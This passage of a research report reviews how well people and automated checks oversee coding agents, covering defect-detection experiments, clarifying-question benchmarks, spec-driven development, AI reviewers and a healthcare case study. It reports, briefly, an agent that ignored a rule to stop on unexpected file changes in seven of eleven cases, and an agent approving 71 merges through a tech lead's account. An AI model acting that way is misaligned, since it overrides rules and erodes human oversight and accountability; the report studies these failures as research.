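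Successful participants also spent longer on a task, 10.8 minutes compared with 5.8. Some of the extra time must have gone into fixing the defect after they found it, so five more minutes would not necessarily have helped the others. Participants spent 62 percent of their time not typing when they found the defect, compared with 43 percent when they missed it, which is consistent with stopping to read or think. Neither eye tracking nor heart rate reliably distinguished success from failure.

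### How the checks failed

In 65 of the 71 cases, participants went beyond the automated checks, for example by running the code or questioning the agent. There were 43 failures.

| What happened | Cases |
|---|---|
| Relied on the automated checks alone | 6 |
| Checked only in a general way, for example by rerunning the supplied example or telling the agent to "check" the code | 23 |
| Tested a specific risk, but not one that would reveal the defect | 5 |
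| Produced a result that revealed the defect, but didn't recognise it | 5 |
| Recognised the defect, but didn't manage to fix it | 4 |

In 29 of the failures, about two-thirds, nobody tested anything specific. A good test for the billing task is one charge followed by an equal refund, which should leave a balance of zero. This test takes a moment to run, but somebody has to think of it, just as somebody has to think to ask what happens to cancelled orders. A company that measured oversight by counting checks would have given full credit to the 23 general checks.

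Participants who rated themselves more skilled in Python fixed more of the silent defects. Beginners fixed 17 percent, intermediate programmers 39 percent and advanced programmers 57 percent. These rates are rough because there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. Experience with AI agents made no detectable difference.

A reader's skill affects whether reading code is worth the money. In the earlier example, a reader who found half of the errors was worth paying when more than 2 percent of changes were faulty. At the same costs, that threshold is about 6 percent for a reader who finds 17 percent of errors and about 1.8 percent for one who finds 57 percent. As agents improve, a company could sensibly stop asking junior developers to read routine code long before it stops asking senior ones, but the junior developers would then get less of the practice that might make them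 good at it.

### Whether a failure wakes people up

Overall, participants didn't look harder after seeing the agent fail, though the researchers had expected them to. They fixed about two in five silent defects whether or not the obvious failure had come first in that round of three tasks.

The timing may have mattered, though. Participants fixed 12 of 24 silent defects (50 percent) when the defect came immediately after the obvious failure, but only 1 of 11 (9.1 percent) when one correct task came in between. This looks like complacency returning after a single success, and the difference remained when the researchers adjusted for task difficulty. But the 9.1 percent comes from only six people. If the extra attention had merely worn off, detection should have fallen back to 39 percent, the rate when participants hadn't yet seen a failure in that round. The theory doesn't explain why they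 would do much worse than that, so chance probably had a large part in the result.

Feedback on their own mistakes seems to have helped more. Participants fixed 28 percent of the silent defects in the first round and 51 percent in the second, after seeing their first-round results. They were no more likely to do extra checks, but more of their checks addressed a specific requirement, and they interpreted the output better. One participant, surprised to have failed a task, suspected a trap and checked more thoroughly from then on. Practice may account for some of the improvement. At the shop, the developer might not learn about the double refund for months, and by then might not remember approving it.

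The experiment is good evidence that people often miss defects when the checks pass, but weak evidence that they get worse at catching them over time. It lasted one session, during which detection improved. It also had no group working without an agent, so it doesn't show how many of the same defects these people would have caught in a colleague's code.

The artificial setting may have both helped and hindered participants in catching errors. A third of the agent's solutions contained a silent defect, so being suspicious should have helped. But nothing depended on the result, and one participant admitted trying less hard because the tasks felt low-stakes. The participants were between 19 and 35, and most rated their Python as intermediate. Experienced engineers who know their own system might do considerably better, though they would also have far more code to check.

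### Reading the tests instead

Developers who stop reading code often plan to read the tests or the specification instead. *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions* (Kaufman and Murali, 2026) examines how well people do this. In the study, 86 Python programmers saw short functions, each with an AI-written assertion about what the result should be, and judged whether the assertion was right.

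One function returned the elements that two lists share, without repeats. For the lists [1, 1, 2] and [1, 4], the correct result is a single 1. The faulty assertion looked plausible but required two 1s, because its expected result kept duplicates from the first list.

The programmers recognized 74 percent of the correct assertions as correct, but only 49 percent of the incorrect ones as incorrect, about what they would have scored by guessing. Their confidence averaged around 4 out of 5 in both cases.

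Suppose 10 of an agent's 100 assertions are wrong. At these rates, a programmer would accept 66.6 of the 90 correct assertions and 5.1 of the 10 wrong ones. About 7 percent of the accepted assertions would still be wrong, so careful reading would have lowered the error rate by less than a third.

Explanations in plain English didn't help overall. Poor explanations led to worse judgments than accurate ones did, and made programmers more confident than they were with no explanation. The assertions came from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Newer models should write fewer wrong assertions, but that wouldn't make people better at spotting those that remain. The participants judged somebody else's functions, so a developer who knew what the code was for might do better.

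Checking is therefore still difficult when people review specifications instead of code. A specification is shorter, but a reader can be just as sure of a wrong specification as of wrong code.

### Understanding code that an agent wrote

A reviewer who doesn't understand a program has little chance of thinking of the right test. In *(Im)Paired Programming*, Balepur, Baumler and colleagues (2026) measured how well people understand code they have just produced with an agent. They had 54 computer science students build a web-based variant of tic-tac-toe on a larger board. About half used an agent that edited their files. The others used a chatbot that couldn't see their code and offered only short, generic snippets, so they had to write most of the code themselves.

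The people who used the agent finished sooner and met more of the requirements. Everyone then answered 12 questions about their own program without being able to look through it.

| Question | Agent users | Chatbot users |
|---|---|---|
| Which of these names appear in your code? | 70% | 79% |
| Which of these two equivalent snippets is yours? | 59% | 96% |
| What is this piece of your code for? | 63% | 86% |
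| What would happen if this piece changed? | 74% | 75% |

Guessing would score 50 percent on the second question, so the agent's users barely recognised their own code. Forgetting which of two equivalent snippets is in the program may not matter much, but not knowing what a piece of code is for is more serious. Yet the agent's users were just as good at predicting the effect of a change, which is arguably what a reviewer most needs. Balepur and colleagues suggest that the prediction questions may have been too easy, or that people can follow what a website does without knowing its code.

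To see whether the lost understanding hurt people later, the researchers asked everyone to extend their game, for example with a reset button and a new way to win. This time everyone had only the chatbot, and the two groups did about equally well. According to the researchers' statistical model, the agent's users lost about 20 percentage points from understanding their code less, but gained back about 18 from starting with better code.

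That breakdown is less certain than the overall result. The researchers randomly assigned the tools but couldn't assign understanding, so students who understood their code may have differed in other ways. The second task also came straight after the first. The disadvantage could grow if a developer returned to the code months later, or shrink if the agent was still available to explain it.

Reviewing the agent's code didn't fully make up for not writing it. Students who approved the agent's changes file by file understood more than those who accepted changes automatically, but still less than the average chatbot user. Only seven students reviewed this way, and they knew slightly more about web development to begin with.

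The agent's users knew that they understood less, and students' ratings of their own understanding matched their scores fairly well. In the planted-defect experiment, by contrast, confidence was nearly useless. People may be better at noticing that they don't understand some code than at noticing that it is wrong. If so, "Can you explain this change?" would be a useful question at review. Most students still preferred the agent, despite knowing that they understood less with it.

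### Whether the skill itself declines

In *Your Programming Students' Cognition with ChatGPT* (2026), students who used the chatbot scored higher on a coding assessment, but right afterwards only 48 percent could accurately recall a line they had submitted, compared with 85 percent of those who worked without AI. This result again concerns memory of particular code rather than programming skill. Balepur and colleagues cite other research, including work by Shen and Tamkin, in which AI help left people worse at learning new skills.

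An older experiment found no such harm. In *Studying the effect of AI Code Generators on Supporting Novice Learners* (2023), beginners who had trained with Codex, an early code generator, later did as well without it as beginners who had never had it. A week later, the Codex group did slightly better, though the difference could have been due to chance. How people use the tool may matter more than whether they use it, and these beginners also practised changing code by hand during the training.

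None of these experiments tests Ekrem's claim about experienced programmers. Testing it would take a study lasting years, because these programmers would have to lose a skill they already have, whereas students can fail to acquire it in the first place. In the planted-defect experiment, better Python programmers fixed more defects, which suggests that skill at writing code helps people find errors. But the evidence that heavy use of agents erodes that skill is mostly testimony, such as an interviewee's remark to Dissanayake and colleagues that "my coding skills are getting rusty".

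### Failures after release

If reviewers were catching far fewer errors, customers should see more failures. DORA, a research programme at Google Cloud, has looked for signs of this in its surveys of software teams. Encore's *State of AI Native Delivery 2026* (2026) cites DORA's estimate that in 2024 every 25 percent increase in AI adoption was associated with a 7.2 percent fall in the stability of software delivery. DORA's 2025 survey of nearly 5,000 people found that teams that used more AI also delivered more, but often at the expense of stability (DORA, 2025). *Announcing the 2025 DORA Report* (Harvey and DeBellis, 2025) describes AI as an amplifier that makes strong teams stronger and exposes the problems of struggling ones. The survey findings are correlations, so they can't show that AI caused the loss of stability.

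A 2026 DORA report on the return on investment in AI contains more alarming figures. According to the blog post *The J-Curve Is Not a Waiting Game* (2026), incidents per pull request rose by 242 percent and monthly incidents by nearly 60 percent. If incidents grew 1.6-fold and incidents per pull request 3.4-fold, the number of pull requests must have fallen by about half, yet the post also describes teams completing more coding tasks. The two figures may have been averaged across companies differently, but neither is a safe estimate of how much worse software has become.

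The same report's financial model uses a much milder assumption, that the share of changes that cause a failure rises from 5 to 6 percent. Even then, a company that went from 1,000 changes a month to 2,000 would see its failures more than double, from 50 to 120. InfoQ's *Spotify More Than Doubled Monthly Code Changes as AI Accelerated Development* (2026) reports that Spotify responded to such an increase in changes by strengthening its testing, its monitoring and its ability to undo a bad release.

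Other evidence suggests that quality has held up. Bug reports per developer did not change significantly in Chen and Stratton's study, and Mergify's customers broke their main codebase less often with AI-assisted changes. CircleCI's newsletter *Your AI software factory has an inventory problem* (Confident Commit, 2026) reports that by August 2026 the success rate for builds of the main codebase had recovered from its five-year low, and teams were repairing broken builds sooner. However, successful builds can still contain undetected defects.

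DX's *State of AI Impact in Engineering Q2 Report* found that code had become easier to maintain but engineers had less confidence in their changes. Failure rates had also become more erratic. At many companies they swung by three percentage points, which is large compared with the industry benchmark of a 4 percent failure rate.

Individual incidents show how failures happen but not how often. The junior engineer who spoke to Chen and Stratton blamed AI-generated code for outages. At the healthcare business that Ferris and Bonilla studied, a faulty monitor set off repeated automatic repairs that disrupted operations. Outages also happened before agents were in use, and weeks without incidents go unreported.

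Even perfect records of failures wouldn't show whether reviewers still catch errors. In the notation of the earlier example, if a team makes *N* changes, a share *q* of them contain a serious error and reviewers find a share *d* of those errors, then

errors that reach users = *N* × *q* × (1 − *d*).

Suppose 10 of every 100 changes contain an error and reviewers catch half, so five errors reach users. If a better agent then makes errors in only five of every 100 changes, but the reviewers stop checking, five errors still reach users. The company's failure rate is the same, even though no one is reviewing the changes.

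A company could estimate *d* by planting harmless defects in its review queue and counting how many its reviewers find, much as security departments test staff with fake phishing emails. Before release, it would have to remove any that the reviewers missed. Some of the defects would need to break no written rule, since reviewers who are good at comparing code with a specification could still miss problems it doesn't cover, such as double refunds.

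## Whether checks on intent can be automated too

Boris Cherny expects Claude to take over decisions about what to build, much as it took over coding. For that to be safe, some automatic check would have to catch errors like the double refund, which broke no written rule. Developers already use several methods that might catch them: agents that ask questions, specifications written before the code, acceptance tests drafted by a model, AI reviewers, and working previews. Each can catch such an error only if it adds information about the shop that the agent lacked.

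### Tests written from a guess

Panayotov (2026), in *A loop needs a ground truth*, describes an agent that seemed to work properly, writing tests first, confirming that they failed, then writing code until they passed. But the agent wrote the tests from a two-line request, so they recorded its guess at what Panayotov wanted. It based the code on the same guess, so the code would almost certainly pass the tests even if the guess was wrong.

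A little probability shows how little such a pass is worth. Let *p* be the chance that the agent has guessed the intent correctly. Let *a* be the chance that its code passes the tests if the guess is right, and *b* the chance that it passes if the guess is wrong. Then

P(right guess, given a pass) = *p* × *a* ÷ [*p* × *a* + (1 − *p*) × *b*].

If the agent writes the tests from its guess, the code passes as often when the guess is wrong as when it is right, so *a* equals *b* and the result is *p*. A guess that was 70 percent likely to be right before the tests ran is still 70 percent likely to be right afterwards, however many tests the agent wrote. The tests can still catch implementation errors, where the code doesn't do what the agent meant it to do.

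Suppose the accounts department supplies one real order with its correct refund. A correct program always passes this test, and 80 percent of incorrect programs fail it. A pass then raises the probability that the program is correct from 70 percent to 0.7 ÷ (0.7 + 0.3 × 0.2), or 92 percent.

Information from outside the agent breaks the circle. This can be an example like that order, a decision by the shop's owner about who gets refunds, or an observation, such as a bank statement showing two payments for one return. A second model that reads the same two-line request adds much less, because it may well make the same guess, as GPT-4.1 and Sonnet often did in DevIntent.

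### Agents that ask questions

An agent that asks about gaps in a request notices them for the person, who still has to answer. An early example is ClarifyGPT, from 2024, which identified ambiguous requirements and asked targeted questions before writing code, as Li and colleagues describe in SWE-Clar. It had a model write several programs for the same request and ran them on the same inputs. If the outputs differed, the request was probably ambiguous, and the model asked about it. The method misses any gap that the model fills the same way every time, and Richter and Papadakis found this to be common.

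*ClarEval* (Li, Wu and Chang, 2026) tested 11 coding agents on vague versions of 750 programming problems. Some versions left out the goal or a technical condition, and others replaced an exact term with a loose one such as "clean up". A scripted user answered the agents' questions. Over a whole conversation, GPT5-Coder recovered 95 percent of the missing conditions and Claude Opus 4.1 recovered 93 percent, while the much older CodeLlama-70B recovered 39 percent. The good agents were very good at asking questions, but their instructions had encouraged them to ask.

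In *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*, Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues (2026) left that decision to the agent. They put three to five gaps into each of 300 tasks, half of them software changes and half database queries. One query had to count "quick pit stops" in motor races, but nothing defined "quick". The agent could use a tool to question a simulated colleague, who answered only if the question was about one of the gaps. The table covers the software tasks, and the agent was allowed three attempts at each.

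| Model | Solved with complete information | Solved when it had to decide what to ask | Share of gaps it asked about |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 84.7% | 5.3% | 36.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 69.1% | 9.4% | 34.6% |
| GPT-5.4 | 67.3% | 1.3% | 27.0% |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 67.3% | 2.0% | 23.5% |

The middle column makes the agents look worse than they would in ordinary work. The researchers kept only gaps that an agent could not fill by searching or guessing, and each task required the agent to fill all of its gaps. Even an agent that asked about 80 percent of the gaps would ask about all four gaps in a typical task only 41 percent of the time (0.8⁴). The last column is a fairer measure, but asking about a third of the gaps is still poor.

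Most of these gaps emerged only during the work. On the database queries, Opus 4.6 asked about 61 percent of the gaps when it could explore the database, compared with 11 percent when it had only the task description. So an agent should explore its environment before it asks questions. It should perhaps also finish asking before it builds, since the agents in SWE-Clar did worse when they alternated between asking questions and writing code.

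SWE-Clar tested newer models and told them to ask the client about anything unclear. GPT-6 Astra delivered 67 of the 100 freelance projects and Claude Opus 5 delivered 63. On average, the nine models stopped asking when the client had fully explained only 34 to 54 percent of the requirements missing from the first request.

Some questions are useless because the user can't answer them. Vijayvargiya, Viswanathan and Neubig (2026), in *Asking What Matters*, give the example of asking someone who reported a bug to describe the cache manager's internal state. They found that users could more often answer questions about behaviour they had seen, and they trained a small model to ask questions that were both relevant and answerable. Given the answers, a coding agent solved 36.8 percent of a set of vague issues, about as many as when GPT-5 asked the questions. The small model asked three questions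 per issue, compared with five for GPT-5. Trinh and colleagues also improved a model's questions through training, so poor judgment about when to ask may be temporary.

A good question also has to reach someone who knows the answer. If the agent had asked the shop's developer what happens to cancelled orders, the developer might have said that they are marked as cancelled and not refunded, as anyone who hadn't worked in accounts would assume.

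### Specifications and acceptance tests

In *spec-driven development*, a person and an agent write down what the software should do before the agent codes it, and this document replaces the chat as the main record of intent. GitHub's Spec Kit, Amazon's Kiro and the open-source OpenSpec all support this. For *Spec-Driven Development as Prescribed and as Practiced*, Agarwal, Singhal and colleagues (2026) interviewed 21 practitioners, eight of whom had built such tools, and examined 266 public projects and discussions on Reddit.

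The practitioners supplied the intent, but agents drafted most of the specifications. Most practitioners who used the tools rather than built them read only parts of the drafts or had other agents review them. In the public projects, 98.3 percent of specification files with a recorded history had a single author, and bots wrote 68.5 percent of the comments on particular lines. People may have discussed the files elsewhere, but the records contain little sign of it.

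Most of the practitioners thought that specifications made agents more reliable, though they could not separate this from the effect of better models. One team on Reddit reported that working from specifications used two to three times as many tokens as ordinary prompting and took about twice as long. The team concluded, "We couldn't prove it improved the code."

*SpecFirst* (2026) offers more favourable evidence. Pass rates rose for every model when one agent probed for the required behaviour and wrote it down before another began coding. But the tests in such an experiment have a fixed answer that the first agent can find. In the study by Ma and colleagues, Opus 4.8 did no better when it had to write its own formal specification than when it worked without one.

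Agarwal and colleagues suggest that much of the benefit of writing a specification may come from making the developer work out what they want. One interviewee reads each draft while asking "is that what I want?" The researchers propose testing this with three groups of developers. One group would write a specification and give it to the agent, another would write one but withhold it, and the third would write none. If withholding the specification made little difference, having a model draft specifications that nobody read would eliminate most of the benefit.

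Specifications also go out of date. Suppose the specification says that a user's session expires after 30 minutes, but the code allows 60. The agent may have ignored the specification, or somebody may have chosen 60 later and forgotten to update the document. An automatic comparison would find the mismatch either way, but it wouldn't show which number the company wanted.

An *acceptance test* checks the software from the user's side. For example, it might check that the shop pays nothing when a support worker presses "Refund" on a cancelled order. A model can write this test in seconds once somebody mentions cancelled orders. Nearly all the interviewees relied on tests that agents had written, mostly acceptance tests or tests of a whole process from start to finish. Only some also reviewed the code by hand.

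When one agent writes the specification, the code and the tests, a single misunderstanding can end up in all three. A person could catch it by reading the tests, but the programmers in Kaufman and Murali's experiment recognised only about half of the wrong assertions. Agarwal and colleagues call for a comparison of the defects that get past three kinds of acceptance criteria: those written by people, those written by agents and reviewed by people, and those written by agents without review. Without that comparison, the popularity of agent-written acceptance tests is not evidence that they keep software in line with what people intended.

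Panayotov addresses this with a tool built around a specification language called Allium. Its agent puts each open decision to a person, records the answer and generates tests from it. The agent may not change a test to make it pass. If a test looks wrong, the agent must return to the specification, and to the person if the intent is unclear. A separate agent compares the code with the specification. It might find, for example, that the code limits how often a user can request a new password, though nobody asked for a limit and no test forbids one. A person then decides whether to keep it. This is a sensible way to bring in outside information, but Panayotov works on the tool and gives no measurements of how well it performs.

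### AI reviewers

AI reviewers take over the reading of specifications and plans. In *A Gated Spec-Driven Workflow*, Abdo and Brom (2026) studied nine pieces of work from seven of their own projects, including programs and books. A reviewing agent checked each specification, plan and task list against a fixed list of possible defects. In the projects with surviving reports, its first review reported a defect serious enough to block the document in 15 of 20 cases. This count doesn't measure the reviewer's accuracy, which also depends on how many of its objections were right and how many defects it missed.

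The weak point was the main agent, which ran its own check after each batch of tasks to see whether any files had changed that shouldn't have. It reported such changes in 11 of 247 checks. The rules required it to stop each time, but it stopped only four times. Most of the changes came from the authors' own requests or from other software on the computer, so ignoring them may have done little harm, but the agent was deciding for itself when the rule applied. Abdo and Brom contrast instructions like this, which a model can ignore, with controls that it cannot edit.

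People often make a reviewer more independent by starting it in a fresh session, where it doesn't see the conversation that produced the code. Abdo and Brom cite an experiment in which a fresh reviewer found more planted errors than a second review in the original session. But it did not do significantly better than a single review in the original session, so the gain from a fresh start looks modest.

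The O'Reilly essay about the bus app argues that AI reviewers who don't know the requirements will miss about half of all security defects. That figure comes from a 2006 estimate and from tests of older tools that scan code for known patterns, not from measurements of AI reviewers. In one such test, which O'Reilly dates to 2024, five tools examined 815 changes that had introduced security weaknesses. They raised no warning on 22 percent of the changes, and 76 percent of their warnings about the weak functions were unrelated to the actual weakness. Unlike those tools, a language model can read requirements along with the code, so it can probably catch a larger share of defects when it is given them. Without the requirements, it has no more basis than a human reviewer for flagging the refund function.

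### A healthcare platform run without reading the code

Someone who can't read code can still try the program. Wang and colleagues argue that agents should show their work through visual previews and interactive summaries, which would most help users with little programming experience. The person still has to judge the result, but a preview makes that far easier. It also lets them compare the software directly with what they want, instead of relying on the agent's account of it.

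An October 2026 case study by Ferris and Bonilla describes a healthcare practice that ran its note-taking, scheduling and payroll on a platform written by coding agents. The operator who directed the agents had no formal training in software engineering and could not have built the platform alone. Ferris and Bonilla interviewed her twice and examined six months of project records.

She delegated the coding and most of the technical review. A separate agent, with no access to the original conversation, reviewed each change, and she sometimes ordered wider audits. For difficult decisions, she had models from several companies answer the same question without seeing one another's replies. She decided what to build and approved each approach before the agents started. She then tried the result on a private copy of the platform, called a *staging* system, and nothing reached real users without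 her approval. She also decided which lessons the agents would carry into later sessions. The agents had no access to the practice's live data.

The operator said, "I don't trust a test just because it passes." She arranged for known failures to be recreated to see whether her tests would catch them. In terms of the formula, this checks whether *b* is small, at least for failures that somebody has already thought of.

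Ferris and Bonilla compared the project's checks with three lists of common security weaknesses and the relevant US health-privacy rules. Nobody had consulted these sources while building the checks, which still covered 69 of the 84 items (82 percent). This is an encouraging result for someone without training, but it doesn't establish that the platform was secure. The lists are public, so they were probably in the models' training data, and they describe dangers common to most software. An agent could not learn from them how this practice wanted its payroll to work.

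Staging worked well for anything the operator could see. The worst failures were in things she could judge only from the software's own reports. Ferris and Bonilla draw on these failures for four questions that apply to any automatic check.

| Question | What went wrong on the platform |
|---|---|
| Does the check observe the outcome itself, or something easier to measure? | Backup monitors confirmed that steps in the process had happened, but never established that a usable backup existed. |
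| Is there evidence that it ran? | An audit stopped running without reporting a failure. |
| Do missing results stay visible? | A report calculated its pass rate only from the checks that had returned a result. |
| Could a wrong result do harm straight away? | A monitor mistook long-running work for a failure and repeatedly tried to repair it, which disrupted operations. |

The third failure is easy to overlook. If 10 of 100 checks crash before reporting a result and the other 90 pass, the reported pass rate is 100 percent.

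Asking the first question would have helped the shop. Its tests checked the refund function's return value, which was easy to measure, but the shop cared about how much money each customer ended up with. A nightly check that no order's refunds exceeded what the customer paid would have caught the double refund the next morning, provided it also counted refunds from the cancellation page.

This is one case with one operator, who helped design the arrangements that Ferris and Bonilla were assessing. The builder and reviewers were all Claude models, so they could have shared blind spots. The study doesn't show that the platform had fewer defects than it would have with a programmer in charge, or that the approach would work elsewhere.

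### What a model can work out for itself

An agent could have proposed that nightly check without knowing anything about this shop, because hardly any business wants to refund more than a customer paid. The best reply to the circularity problem is that an unconfirmed guess may still be very good, and *p* could rise until confirmation is rarely worth the trouble. Most of what people want from software is what other people want from similar software, and much of the rest has left traces in old messages, complaints and code.

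SWE-Clar provides some evidence for this. GPT-5.6 Luna met over a third of the clients' individual requirements without asking anything. When the nine models could ask questions, their programs met 78 to 89 percent, even though the client had fully explained at most about half of the hidden requirements. Partial answers and the files supplied with each project account for some of the difference, but working out requirements from such material is the skill in question.

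A model can also recover intent that people recorded long ago and forgot. The O'Reilly author built a tool that has a model collect requirements before it reviews code. When the tool examined Gson, Google's widely used library for reading JSON data, the model inferred from users' old reports, some dating back to 2016, how the library should handle empty values. It then found that Gson silently accepted a repeated label if the label's first value was empty. Thousands of existing tests had missed the bug. The model wrote a failing test and then a fix, which Google's project merged after the author had read it. The discovery depended on observations from outside the code, but nobody had to answer new questions.

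*Agentic Context Learning with Self-Discovered Specification* (2026) reports a similar effect on tasks that came with supporting material. A reader could infer only 23.3 percent of the requirements from the user's request, but models did better when they first derived a specification from the material. They did worse with a specification that didn't fit the task than with none at all.

Giving agents more of a company's records has the same risk. An agent might infer the rule about cancellations from the shop's payment history, but it might also infer rules that nobody wants. If support workers had spent a year paying some customers twice, the history would contain that pattern too, and somebody would have to say it was a mistake.

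### What somebody has to decide

The rule about cancelled orders was a fact about the shop, and an agent could have learned it. Other questions have no answer yet. Suppose a customer buys a lamp as a present and the recipient returns it. Should the refund go to the buyer or the recipient? If this has never happened at the shop, no record contains the answer and the accounts department doesn't know either. Panayotov's example run ends with a question of this kind, about whether the system should delete an expired password-reset token or keep it for audit.

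An agent could predict the owner's choices and might usually be right. For small, easily reversed choices, the owner could reasonably let the agent decide and look at the results later. But the owner would then be handing over a decision, which is different from having the agent find out what the shop already wanted. The distinction matters most when people's interests conflict. The buyer and the recipient can't both have the money, and a better model of the owner's habits won't make the choice fair to both.

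People also change their minds when they see what they asked for. Agarwal and colleagues' interviewees kept refining their specifications as the software took shape, and some built a prototype first because they had only a vague idea of what they wanted. The experiments on clarifying questions can't capture this because their simulated users held the complete answers from the start, so an agent could succeed by extracting them. Even a score of 100 percent on such a test wouldn't show that an agent can help the many clients who don't yet know what they want.

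With the tool Panayotov describes, the agent stops to ask such a question only if the next piece of work depends on the answer. Otherwise, it saves the question for later. This reduces interruptions without letting the agent silently decide the matter itself. But the agent has to recognise that a question exists, which the models in HiL-Bench often failed to do.

Other decisions need a person because somebody has to answer for them. The healthcare operator could not judge most of the code, but she approved every release, so the practice knew whom to ask if one went wrong. Such approval can easily become a formality. Abdo and Brom cite a twelve-week study of a financial technology startup that had begun requiring someone other than a change's author to approve it. Of the 263 changes merged under this rule, 71 were approved only by an agent using the tech lead's account. If one of those 71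 had paid customers twice, the tech lead would have had to explain the agent's decision.
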